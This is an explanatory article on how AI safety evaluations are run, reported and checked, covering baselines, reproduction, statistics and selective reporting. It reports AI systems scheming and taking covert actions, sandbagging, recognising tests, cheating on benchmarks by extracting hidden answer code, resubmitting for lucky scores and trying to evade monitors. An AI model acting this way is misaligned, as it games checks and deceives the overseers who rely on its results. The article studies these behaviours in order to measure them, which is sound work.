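# How evaluations of AI safety interventions are published, reported and checked by outsiders

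## What is evaluated, who publishes it and what checking means

A safety intervention is a change to an AI model, or to the system around it, intended to reduce harmful behaviour or misuse. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic test these changes and publish some of the results, as do nonprofit testing groups, government institutes and university researchers. A typical result is a number, such as the share of dangerous requests that a chatbot still answers after its developer adds a filter. Governments, customers and other researchers then have to decide how much to trust that number. Much of the testing happens inside the companies that build the models, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* noted in November 2026, so the organisation reporting that an intervention works is often the one that built it.

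### Training, filters and monitoring

Safety training changes the model itself. After a model has learned from a large body of text, its developer trains it further to decline certain requests, such as those for help with a weapon. Developers also make "helpful-only" versions for testing. These answer any request, including harmful ones, as OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes one such version, with reduced safety training, which the company used to measure how well the model could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign.

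A misuse filter is a separate program that sits between the model and the user and leaves the model itself unchanged. It is usually a classifier, which sorts text into categories such as harmful and harmless. *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* (2024) tested filters on the single task of stopping a chatbot from helping anyone build a bomb. Many classifiers give each exchange a probability of harm, and the developer sets the threshold above which the system blocks it. A low threshold stops more attacks but also refuses more harmless questions, so the researchers treated wrongly refused requests as a drawback of the defence.

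Monitoring means watching what a model does while it works and raising an alarm or stopping the work when something looks wrong. It matters most for agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a code editor or a web browser. Business Standard reports that in October 2026 OpenAI described tests of its monitors against recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by AI agents to evade or disable the monitors.

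One product can have all of these at once, so a test result means little unless the reader knows which were running. For example, Anthropic discloses in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that it tested the model as an agent without the extra safeguards that customers get.

### Why a test of an intervention needs a baseline

Most AI evaluations measure capability, or what a model can do. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could succeed half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person about 11 hours. The estimate turned out to be shaky, for a reason explained below, but it describes one system and can be understood without testing a second version of the model. A human score on the same tasks helps readers interpret such a figure, and *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement,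 Evaluation and Science, 2026) recommends collecting one where the purpose of the evaluation calls for it.

A test of an intervention needs a baseline, which is the result without the intervention. In an invented example, a developer sends 200 dangerous requests to a model with a new filter, and the model answers 12 of them, or 6%. The filter might explain that low rate, but so might earlier safety training or requests so badly worded that the model would have refused them anyway. The developer therefore sends the same requests to the same model with the filter off. If the model answers 14, the filter blocked almost nothing. If it answers 60, or 30%, the filter cut the rate by 24 percentage points, and that difference is the claimed effect. For the claim to be complete, the developer also has to report who the attackers were, how hard they tried and what drawbacks the filter had.

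Testing guidance separates questions about capability from questions about safeguards. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives separate advice for claims about capability, claims about safeguards and comparisons between models. Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), written for an association of AI developers, describes a capability assessment and a mitigations assessment as two stages. The government network's guide leaves out safeguard testing and tests of propensity, meaning how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. But a propensity test can become a test of an intervention if someone runs it before and after a round of safety training.

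The same run can help measure both a model's capabilities and the effect of its safety mitigations. OpenAI gave some outside testers of GPT-5 access with the safety filters disabled and access to a helpful-only model, according to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). OpenAI says the testing with and without mitigations was meant to probe underlying capabilities, since a model that refuses a task reveals little about whether it could do it. But measuring the mitigations' effect also requires a run without them, to compare with a run that has them. Whoever writes the report decides whether readers see the two results side by side.

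### The publishers and their documents

The most familiar document is the system card, which a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that most developers of the most advanced models publish their safety evaluations in reports of this type. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, has one part on capabilities and another on safeguards. The cards can be long, but NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) observed that details of how a company reached its results can be scant.

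A risk report is different because it has to argue for a conclusion. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's rulebook for managing severe risks, commits it to publishing one every three to six months, separately from model releases. Each report must cover all of Anthropic's publicly released models and some that it uses only internally. It must also set out the evidence and explain why the company thinks the remaining risk is justified. System cards can then use the report as support. For example, the card for Claude Opus 5.5 relies on the August 2026 risk report for its judgement that catastrophic harm from misalignment is unlikely.

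Developers also write research papers, which are mostly about whether a method works and may not involve a product. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), for example, is an Anthropic paper about a misuse filter.

Outside evaluators are people or organizations that the developer doesn't employ. METR, a nonprofit, concentrates on what models can do on their own. SecureBio, another nonprofit, tests both biological capabilities and the effectiveness of safeguards. The developer's system card often includes a summary of the outside evaluators' findings, and some evaluators publish a fuller report on their own websites. METR's *Evaluation reports* marks each entry "Partnership" or "No company involvement". Of the eleven entries it listed between September 2024 and November 2025, eight were partnerships, and the other three were about Chinese models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families. METR also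 publishes reviews of developers' risk assessments. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists these reviews separately from METR's own tests.

Government institutes entered the field in 2023 and 2024. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that only governments can test for national-security risks, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. That institute is now called the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both tested GPT-5's safeguards as well as its capabilities before release. They don't publish everything. techUK (2024), a trade association, reported early on that the British institute would keep its methods confidential and release selected parts of its results.

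Academic groups mostly publish research papers and comments on method. When the US standards agency NIST drafted guidance on benchmark tests and asked for help, Princeton researchers submitted their findings on the reliability of AI agents, in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices for making evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible "are only beginning to emerge".

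### From the test to the published page

Suppose a company runs the invented filter test itself. Its safety team first decides what the filter has to prevent and against whom. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends writing this down as a requirement before gathering any evidence. Its example turns a usage rule against cyber attacks into a statement that the safeguards must stop users from carrying them out. The team also picks the 200 requests. If an outside evaluator runs the test instead, the evaluator picks the requests, but the developer still decides which versions of the model the evaluator can access and for how long.

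Whoever runs the test then chooses the prompts, the tools and the number of attempts, and these choices can change the result considerably. In a cyber test by the British institute, raising the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) improved performance by up to 59%, and OpenAI notes that performance was still rising at 100 million. The results of testing a filter presumably also depend on the number of attempts, since an attacker who can try fifty times is more likely to get through than one who tries once.

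The next step is grading, which means deciding which answers count as harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers* uses an automated grader that checks each answer against a list of topics, and the researchers set how many topics an answer must cover to count. If they raise that number, fewer of the same answers count as successful attacks. *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* uses human judges because an automated grader that defines harm would, by definition, be a perfect defence if it were installed as a filter.

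Grading choices can greatly change a result. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on METR's tasks, for instance by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Counting those attempts as failures gave the estimate of about 11 hours, discarding them gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR chose how to count the attempts, published all three figures and said that it considered none of them robust.

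Evaluators told NPR that no standard governs what goes into reports on AI safety evaluations, so the people writing a report and their managers choose which results to include. Anthropic has a written process for its risk reports. Internal experts draft the report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of carrying out the policy) give final approval. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, normally receive the report after that approval. They have to approve it themselves only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose.

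Redaction, the removal of passages before publication, is also the company's decision. Anthropic promises to acknowledge each redaction and to try to give a brief reason for it. Invited evaluators may also need the company's approval to publish. OpenAI's published contract excerpts require outside assessors to get this approval in writing, and its communications and legal team had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. Lucas Sato, a METR staff member, listed what was removed after an earlier review of its GPT-5 report: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report to OpenAI.

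The developer then chooses when to release the system card. In an in-house test, one company makes every decision, from the wording of the requests to the publication date. An invited evaluator decides how to run the test, grade the results and draft the report, but the developer still controls access and often has final approval.

### Reproduction, replication and review

"Checking" can mean several activities with different requirements. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) gives the standard definitions of two of them. Reproduction means getting consistent results from the same data, methods and code, while replication means asking the same question again with new data.

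To reproduce the invented filter result, an outsider would send the original 200 requests to the same model, with and without the same filter, grade the answers with the same code, and check whether the counts are again 60 and 12. A rerun might give 13 instead of 12, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. A partial reproduction takes less work: it starts from the transcripts, the saved records of requests and answers, and repeats only the grading and the arithmetic. That would reveal a miscount or overly lenient grading, but not whether the developer ran the test with a stricter filter than customers get.

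To replicate the result, the outsider would write 200 new requests of the same kind. Suppose the model answers 54 of them without the filter and 18 with it, an effect of 18 percentage points where the developer reported 24. According to the National Academies, two studies replicate if their results are consistent given the uncertainty in the thing under study. The standard error of an effect is roughly how far it would typically move with a different draw of 200 requests. If the filter can only turn answers into refusals, the standard error of the original effect is √(0.24 × 0.76 / 200), or about 3 points, and that of the new effect is about 2.7 points. The standard error of the gap between the two effects is about 4 points. The observed gap of 6 points is only one and a half times that, so the results are compatible.

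Replication can also expose a problem that reproduction cannot. If the developer had trained the filter on the same 200 requests used to test it, everyone who reran them would get the same good result. Only new requests would show that the filter does worse on attacks it has not seen.

Review means judging an argument. Suppose the developer concludes from its test that the model is safe to release. A reviewer can accept both figures and still object that 12 successful attacks in 200 is enough for an attacker who can keep trying. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives a worked example of such an argument, known as a safety case, for safeguards against misuse. Review can also improve the tests. OpenAI tested how dangerous its downloadable gpt-oss model could become after hostile retraining. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat the experiment, so the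 company asked outsiders to examine its methods and results, and it changed the final procedure after their comments. But a reviewer who has only the document cannot tell whether the 60 and the 12 are true.

| Check | Model, with and without the intervention | Original test items | Transcripts | Document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial reproduction (regrading) | No | Only as they appear in the transcripts | Yes | Yes, for the number to match |
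| Full reproduction | Yes | Yes | No, the rerun makes new ones | Yes |
| Replication | Yes | No, but new ones of the same kind | No | Yes, with enough detail to copy the method |
| Review of the argument | No | No, though they help | No, though they help | Yes |

Both forms of reproduction also need the grading rules or code.

The public nearly always gets the document. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blog post published four days after OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2, goes through the card part by part, which is purely review. Anyone with an account can also send new requests to the released model. In the invented case, that person could find the 18 answers in 200 that get past the filter. They could not find the 54 given without the filter, because the model on sale comes with the filter on. Even outside assessors may not get an unfiltered model. OpenAI says that by default it gives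 them only models intended to be public or ready for production.

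## What a claimed effect states

Nobody could check the claim "The new filter cut harmful answers by 24 percentage points" from that sentence alone. The developer also has to specify the intervention, the baseline, the checkpoint (the saved version of the model that took the test), the test set, the grader, the measure, the uncertainty and the side effects. The measure converts graded answers into a number, such as a difference in percentage points or a ratio. Side effects are any other changes the intervention caused, such as a change in how often the model refuses harmless requests.

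Kaur points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) that a failure rate depends on the test as well as on the model. It is also easy to rely on a weak baseline. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic found that biased reasoning had decreased across its production models over time. The company hypothesised that updated training environments were responsible and offered some evidence. But successive models differ in many ways at once, so the trend can't isolate the effect of the new environments. A cleaner test would compare two copies of one model, one trained with the new environments and one without.

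### Training o3 and o4-mini against covert actions

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, came much closer to a complete claim in a joint experiment. Each published a summary, OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) and Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). A model is scheming when it pretends to share its developer's aims while secretly pursuing others. The researchers couldn't observe scheming directly, so they counted covert actions, which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. Examples include lying, sabotaging useful work and sandbagging, or doing badly on a test on purpose.

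The intervention was deliberative alignment, a form of safety training. OpenAI wrote a short list of principles, beginning with a ban on covert actions and strategic deception, and trained versions of its models o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about them before acting. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment*, the training data also included examples meant to stop the models from becoming too cautious and refusing normal requests.

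The training covered only one kind of covert behaviour, secretly breaking rules. The test set was much broader, with 26 evaluations containing more than 180 environments (simulated situations where the model has a task), ranging from software engineering to corporate work and game theory. Different researchers built these environments independently and with different methods, so that it would be hard to score well by memorising the training examples.

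The share of runs with covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, which OpenAI summarises as a roughly 30-fold reduction. Some serious failures remained. In some, the model never considered the principles, and in others it reasoned about them but took a covert action anyway.

OpenAI also tried the training on Chat Deception, an internal test made of conversations representative of real use, where deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. The company warns that the two tests use different methods and aren't directly comparable, and it doesn't fully understand why this reduction was smaller. The reduction was smaller only in relative terms, since the training removed 55% of the deception in Chat Deception and 97% of o3's covert actions. In percentage points it was larger, at 17.2 compared with 12.6. The drop in percentage points is the number of fewer deceptive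 replies in every hundred, which readers can't work out from a headline of "30 times".

| Part of the claim | In the anti-scheming study |
|---|---|
| Intervention | Training to reason about written principles against covert actions |
| Baseline | o3 and o4-mini without that training |
| Checkpoint | Specially trained versions of o3 and o4-mini |
| Test set | 26 evaluations, more than 180 environments |
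| Grader | Not described in the two summaries |
| Measure | Rate of covert actions, before and after |
| Uncertainty | No interval in the two summaries |
| Side effects | More frequent mentions of being tested; no refusal rate in the two summaries |

OpenAI links to a full paper and sample transcripts. Apollo led the evaluations and the analysis, but it also helped develop the intervention it was evaluating. It built training environments, and the two teams shared their training and test data.

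### When a model recognises the test

Both organisations single out evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, as a side effect that threatens the result. If a model behaves well because it has noticed the test, the test no longer measures how it would behave elsewhere. Apollo describes a case where o3 had to grade a transcript of itself sandbagging, after being told that discovery of the sandbagging would stop its deployment. Sometimes it graded honestly only because it correctly guessed that the situation was a test.

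Anti-scheming training made such guesses more common. The share of samples in which o3 explicitly reasoned about being evaluated rose from 2.3% to 4.5%, and for o4-mini it rose from 0.9% to 5.5%. Apollo also compared an early and a late checkpoint from an experimental OpenAI training run that aimed only at capabilities, and the share rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. If a developer uses an older checkpoint as the baseline for a newer one, the newer one may therefore look safer partly because it is better at spotting tests.

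To find out whether awareness of being tested changes behaviour, the researchers edited o3's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before acting. Covert actions increased when they removed thoughts about being tested and decreased when they added them. This shows that awareness can lower the measured rate, but not how much of the fall from 13% to 0.4% is due to it.

Suppose that o3's 0.4% rate of covert actions after training and its 4.5% rate of mentioning a test describe the same runs, and that every sample mentioning a test would otherwise have contained a covert action. The rate of covert actions after training would then have been 4.9%, still well below the 13% before training. The same calculation for o4-mini gives 5.8%, against 8.7% before training. The models' stated awareness of being tested therefore can't account for the whole reduction, though awareness they didn't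 state might.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for evaluation awareness that models don't express in their answers. They studied six models whose weights anyone can download, comparing each model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) on 16 pairs of prompts, one announcing a real user and the other an AI evaluator. They used the average difference as a direction along which to score new prompts. At each model's best layer, this score separated test questions from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet an automated grader found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. The score barely predicted which answers would contain such a sign, with a correlation below 0.19 in every model.

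That weak link may mean that the models often notice a test without mentioning it, or that the internal score partly reflects differences in wording between benchmark questions and ordinary chat. When the researchers pushed activations towards the "evaluator" side, the models they tried mentioned tests more, which suggests that the score captures something real. Either way, counting explicit mentions could miss many cases in which a model notices a test. Heidari and colleagues also cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model too often mentioned being tested.

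One response is to measure separately whether the model recognizes the test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) counts unprompted mentions of a test and also asks the model directly to tell evaluations from real use. The comparison includes records of real tasks, so researchers can work out whether the task or the simulated environment reveals the test. This can identify an unrealistic test, but it can't prove that a model behaves the same when it doesn't suspect one. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a model that merely reacts to quirks of test questions from one that strategically behaves well when it detects them, though the two look identical within the test.

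The anti-scheming study also tested a model with a known problem. The researchers trained o4-mini to have a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor, which they called "GPT-5", and then applied the anti-scheming training. This largely suppressed the goal, though the researchers still found lapses when they made further attempts to provoke the model. Apollo notes that nobody made the model resist the anti-scheming training, which a real schemer might do.

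### How precise is a thirtyfold reduction?

Luck would affect the result even if no model ever recognised a test. To see how much, suppose 1,000 runs without the intervention produce 130 failures and 1,000 runs with it produce 4. These invented counts give the same failure rates as o3's, and the ratio is 13% / 0.4% = 32.5.

The usual way to put an interval around a ratio is to work with its logarithm, because a ratio can't go below zero but can become very large. The standard error of the logarithm is

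√(1/130 − 1/1,000 + 1/4 − 1/1,000) ≈ 0.506.

The natural logarithm of 32.5 is 3.48. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a range of 2.49 to 4.47, which converts back to a 95% interval of about 12 to 88. (If the experiment were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value.) So when the estimate is "about 30 times", the true value could easily be 15 times or 70 times.

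Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the 1/4, that is, from the four remaining failures. With two failures the ratio would have been 65, and with eight about 16. The difference in percentage points is much steadier, at 12.6 points with an interval of roughly 10.5 to 14.7. The better an intervention works, the less reliable the ratio becomes, unless the testers add more runs.

If the intervention works so well that no failures appear at all, the ratio has no finite value. The testers can still say how high the true failure rate might be. If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a clean result, at the usual 95% level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

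(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. A thousand runs without a failure therefore rule out failure rates above about 0.3%, but not a rate of 0.1%.

Kaur traces this bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and calculates that ruling out a 1% rate takes 299 clean runs. By the same formula, ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. Showing that an intervention has halved a rare harm is harder still. Kaur gives the example of a test with 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, where the harm rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%. A clean result is 0.77 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one, so it is barely evidence for either.

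Making a test better at distinguishing safe models from unsafe ones can help more than making it longer. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an attack campaign succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. A single failed campaign is as informative as roughly 4,400 ordinary benchmark prompts that produce no harm, when the harm occurs once in a thousand prompts. But a campaign that succeeds equally often against both kinds of model gives no evidence about which kind is being tested, however high its success rate.

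These calculations treat every run as independent, and runs in the same environment usually aren't. If a simulated office makes lying unusually tempting, the model will probably lie in many of its runs there. The survey statistician Leslie Kish gave a correction for this in 1965, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies to language models. The correction, called the design effect, is

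1 + ρ × (B − 1),

where B is the number of runs per environment and ρ is the intra-environment correlation, the share of the total variation that comes from differences between environments.

If the 1,000 invented runs took place in 20 environments, 50 in each, with a correlation of 0.1, the design effect would be 1 + 0.1 × 49 = 5.9. The runs would then be as informative as 1,000 / 5.9, or about 170, independent runs. A clean result would rule out only rates above about 1.8%, rather than 0.3%. If the same correction applied to both halves of the earlier comparison, the interval of 12 to 88 would widen to roughly 3 to 360. This interval is only a rough guide because the method works poorly with so few effective failures. Running both versions in the same environments would recover some precision.

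More runs in the same 20 environments would hardly help. Ten thousand of them would give only as much precision as about 197 independent runs, and no number of runs could give more than the precision of 200. Spreading the original 1,000 runs over 180 environments would give the precision of nearly 690 independent runs. The variety of the OpenAI and Apollo test set therefore improves precision as well as realism. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that correcting for grouped questions made the standard error up to three times as large in real data.

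None of these intervals accounts for errors by the grader. If the grader marks 4 of 1,000 runs as failures, a 0.4% rate of wrongly flagging runs with no failure could explain all four. If the intervention taught the model to hide its failures from the grader, the true number would be higher. Running the same automated grader again may not fix these errors, because its repeated verdicts can be correlated. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) uses the same formula to calculate how many independent verdicts the repeated ones are worth.

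For its *o1 System Card*, OpenAI (2024) had GPT-4o check about 100,000 responses for deception, and it flagged 0.17% of them. This monitor had been 92% accurate on a small validation set. It can't have wrongly flagged 8% of honest answers, or it would have flagged thousands of responses instead of 180. But readers can't tell from overall accuracy how many deceptive answers it missed. If it missed half and raised no false alarms, the true rate would be twice the published one.

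### Which version took the test

That system card also led to a dispute about checkpoints. OpenAI lists two versions of o1, a near-final checkpoint and the version released on 5 December 2024. It ran its safety evaluations, such as tests of refusals, on the released version. But the external red teaming, in which outsiders try to provoke harmful behaviour, and the "preparedness" evaluations, which look for dangerous capabilities, used the near-final checkpoint. OpenAI had improved how well the released version followed instructions and requested formats, but judged that the results from the near-final checkpoint still applied.

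In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* (2024), Mowshowitz objected that the published data did not reflect the released model. He quoted an OpenAI employee who said that the preparedness tests had run on an earlier checkpoint "that does not follow instructions as well". Such a model can fail a dangerous-capability test by answering in the wrong format, even when it is able to do the task. Going by OpenAI's list of checkpoints, Mowshowitz's objection is fair for the preparedness results but does not apply to the refusal tests.

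Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, defended the decision in a CNBC interview carried by NBC Los Angeles in May 2025. He said the later changes were minor and wouldn't have caused significant jumps in the model's intelligence or reasoning, but admitted OpenAI had missed an opportunity to explain the difference more clearly. Both sides relied on judgement about what the extra training had done, and repeating some of the tests on the released model would have given better evidence.

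OpenAI explains that the monitor read responses from o1-preview, an earlier model, but reports the deception figure as a share of o1's responses.

The next month, OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* again listed a near-final and a launched checkpoint, but was more specific about which tests used each. The red teaming and two persuasion tests with human participants used the near-final checkpoint, and everything else used the launched one.

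Later training can weaken a safety intervention's effect. Apollo and OpenAI tested this by giving o4-mini more capabilities training after its anti-scheming training. Covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, which is still far below the 8.7% measured before anti-scheming training, but the reduction shrank from 29-fold to 11-fold. A developer that published the 29-fold figure but released the model with the extra training would overstate the effect by a wide margin. A complete claim names the exact checkpoint on each side of the comparison, and ideally the grader doesn't know which checkpoint wrote each answer.

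### When the intervention is the best of many

OpenAI and Apollo tested one training method. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which Anthropic published in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents try many methods and reported the best. They chose ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). For each failure, they picked a small open-weight model that still had plenty of room to improve.

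Five agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any result, trained the small model for about 30 minutes and received a score from a separate evaluation program. It then tried again, with access to the other agents' results. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on the test questions.

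The measure was the share of the remaining gap that a method closed:

(new score − baseline score) / (perfect score − baseline score).

If a model scores 60% before training and 90% after it, the method has closed 75% of the gap to 100%. The researchers measured each failure with three to five benchmarks and combined the results with a geometric mean. This mean falls to zero if any benchmark does not improve, so an agent couldn't win by doing very well on one benchmark and neglecting another.

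The researchers kept one more benchmark hidden from the agents. On all ten failures, the method that led on the visible benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the hidden one. The researchers then used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so they needed a different final test for the ones they chose. They used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and questions another. The chosen methods did better than the baseline on almost every failure and conversation length, and they also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is good evidence that the agents' methods did more than exploit the visible benchmarks.

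The size of the improvement is less certain. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in the paper version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, that each winning score is the best of roughly 150 and therefore biased upwards. If 150 equally good methods were each tested on 200 questions that the model gets right half the time, luck alone would typically move a score by about 3.5 percentage points, and the best of the 150 would come out around 9 points above its true level. Averaging over several benchmarks reduces this bias in the real study but doesn't remove it. The researchers caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), none of which became a reported result. In 26 of the 39, the agent had resubmitted the same method, apparently to get a luckier score. A developer that runs many tests and publishes only the favourable ones introduces the same upward bias.

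Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, covering seven of the ten failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%. But each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing a score, whereas the agents did so repeatedly. Chen and colleagues say that it is not a direct comparison, and that researchers at leading AI companies might have had the resources and time to do better. Automated search with repeated feedback beat single attempts by experienced people, but how those people would have done with the same feedback is unknown.

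The study is unusually informative about side effects. The researchers tested every method for its effect on general knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following, and disqualified it if any score fell clearly outside the range of chance. Each test had only 200 to 300 questions, so a drop of up to 11 to 13 points could pass. Instruction-following fell on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. Chen and colleagues explain that each drop is within its own margin of error and that the check "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged". But if each score were independently as likely to rise as to fall, all ten would fall only about once in a thousand times. The tests reuse the same questions, so they aren't fully independent, but the training probably did make the models somewhat worse at following instructions.

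The summaries of the blog and paper versions of the study both say that the methods "largely" preserve general capability, but only the paper keeps that qualifier when it reports the main results. The paper's title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, which fits the evidence better.

In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best solution scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. This experiment is closer to a real product, but Sonnet 5 had been optimising for Petri, so the 65% is weaker evidence than a score on a test it had not optimised for.

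Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that their benchmarks are only stand-ins for misbehaviour in real use, and that they did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training, a test Apollo and OpenAI ran on o4-mini. The results also may not carry over to problems that are hard to score. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2026) argue that on such problems automated research could look convincing while containing serious errors that neither people nor AI agents notice.

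## Which evaluations get published

Selective reporting means publishing some tests, measures or results and leaving out others because of what they showed. A single good result is hard to interpret if readers don't know whether the developer ran one test or thirty. Chen and colleagues disclosed that their agents had made 1,601 attempts, so readers could tell that each winning method was the best of many.

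### How results drop out

In the earlier invented example, a developer tests a new filter by sending 200 dangerous requests to a model with and without it. That developer might instead never run the test, for lack of time or because it expects a bad result. Fortune (2024), citing people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI gave its staff only nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before launch, and a deadline like that presumably rules some tests out. An unrun test has no result to omit, so not running it counts as selective only if the developer avoided it on purpose. The developer might also run the test, find that the filter blocks almost nothing, and leave the result unpublished.

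Changing the measure after seeing the results is harder to notice than not publishing, because a report still appears. Suppose a model answers just as many dangerous requests with a filter on as with it off, but its answers happen to be shorter. The developer could then report that the filter reduces harmful detail, as if it had planned to measure that from the start. The claim may be true, but a developer that tries five measures and reports only the best is more likely to find an apparent improvement by chance than one that tries a single measure.

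A developer can also publish all its evaluations, but late. If an unfavourable result appears six months after the model's release, customers have already chosen the model and the developer may have replaced it.

The effect of leaving out unfavourable tests is easy to calculate. Suppose the filter does nothing, and each test has a 5% chance of making it look effective anyway. The chance that one test correctly shows no effect is 0.95, so the chance that 20 independent tests all do so is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The chance that at least one test makes the useless filter look good is therefore

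1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64, or 64%.

| Independent tests of a useless filter | Chance of at least one favourable result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 60 | 95% |

This can happen without cheating if twenty teams each run one test in good faith and only the team with the exciting result writes it up. Results from tests that share the same requests tend to be correlated, so in practice the chance of a false success is usually lower than in the table. Readers can also correct for multiple tests, but only if they know how many were run. For 20 tests, the Bonferroni correction lowers the false-alarm rate allowed for each test to 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025, which brings the chance of any false success back to about 5%.

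### What the transparency indices measure

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 criteria, giving a point for each item that a company makes public. The average was about 40, down from 58 in 2024. The drop may not mean that companies became less open, because most of the criteria changed. Of the 100 criteria in 2025, 55 were new, 36 adapted older ones and only 9 stayed the same. Several were also stricter. For example, a developer could previously earn a point for almost any clear description of what its model can do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for.

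The group of companies changed as well. Wan and colleagues scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, and only seven companies prepared their own disclosure reports, down from 14 the year before. The researchers gathered information on the other six from public documents. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, so Mistral's score may have fallen by 37 points partly because it didn't send one. Meta and OpenAI did send reports and still lost 29 and 14 points, though the harder criteria could explain some of that. AI21 Labs clearly took a step backwards, because it published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but left them out in 2025.

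For safety interventions, a few criteria matter more than the average. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their main model could do, but only four tested its risks before release and published the results at launch. Eight listed the safety measures they had applied in training. Of these, only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published any test of whether the measures worked. The other five (AI21 Labs, Amazon, DeepSeek, Google and Writer) published no evidence of an effect that met the criterion. These counts cover models released by May 2025, so they are weak evidence about later ones.

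In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Of the 37 criteria, 35 carried over from the previous edition. Of the eight companies in both editions, four got a lower grade and only Meta got a higher one.

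But those grades cover far more than publication, including military use of AI. Even the grade for information sharing, where Anthropic's B+ was the best, depends partly on whether a company answered the institute's survey and endorsed a statement on superintelligence. None of the ten indicators behind that grade measures how many tests a company ran or published. The institute also criticizes "gaping holes" in xAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, with no data on whether its models can do AI research. xAI didn't return the survey. It may never have run such a test, or it may have run one without publishing the result.

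### Which subjects researchers write about

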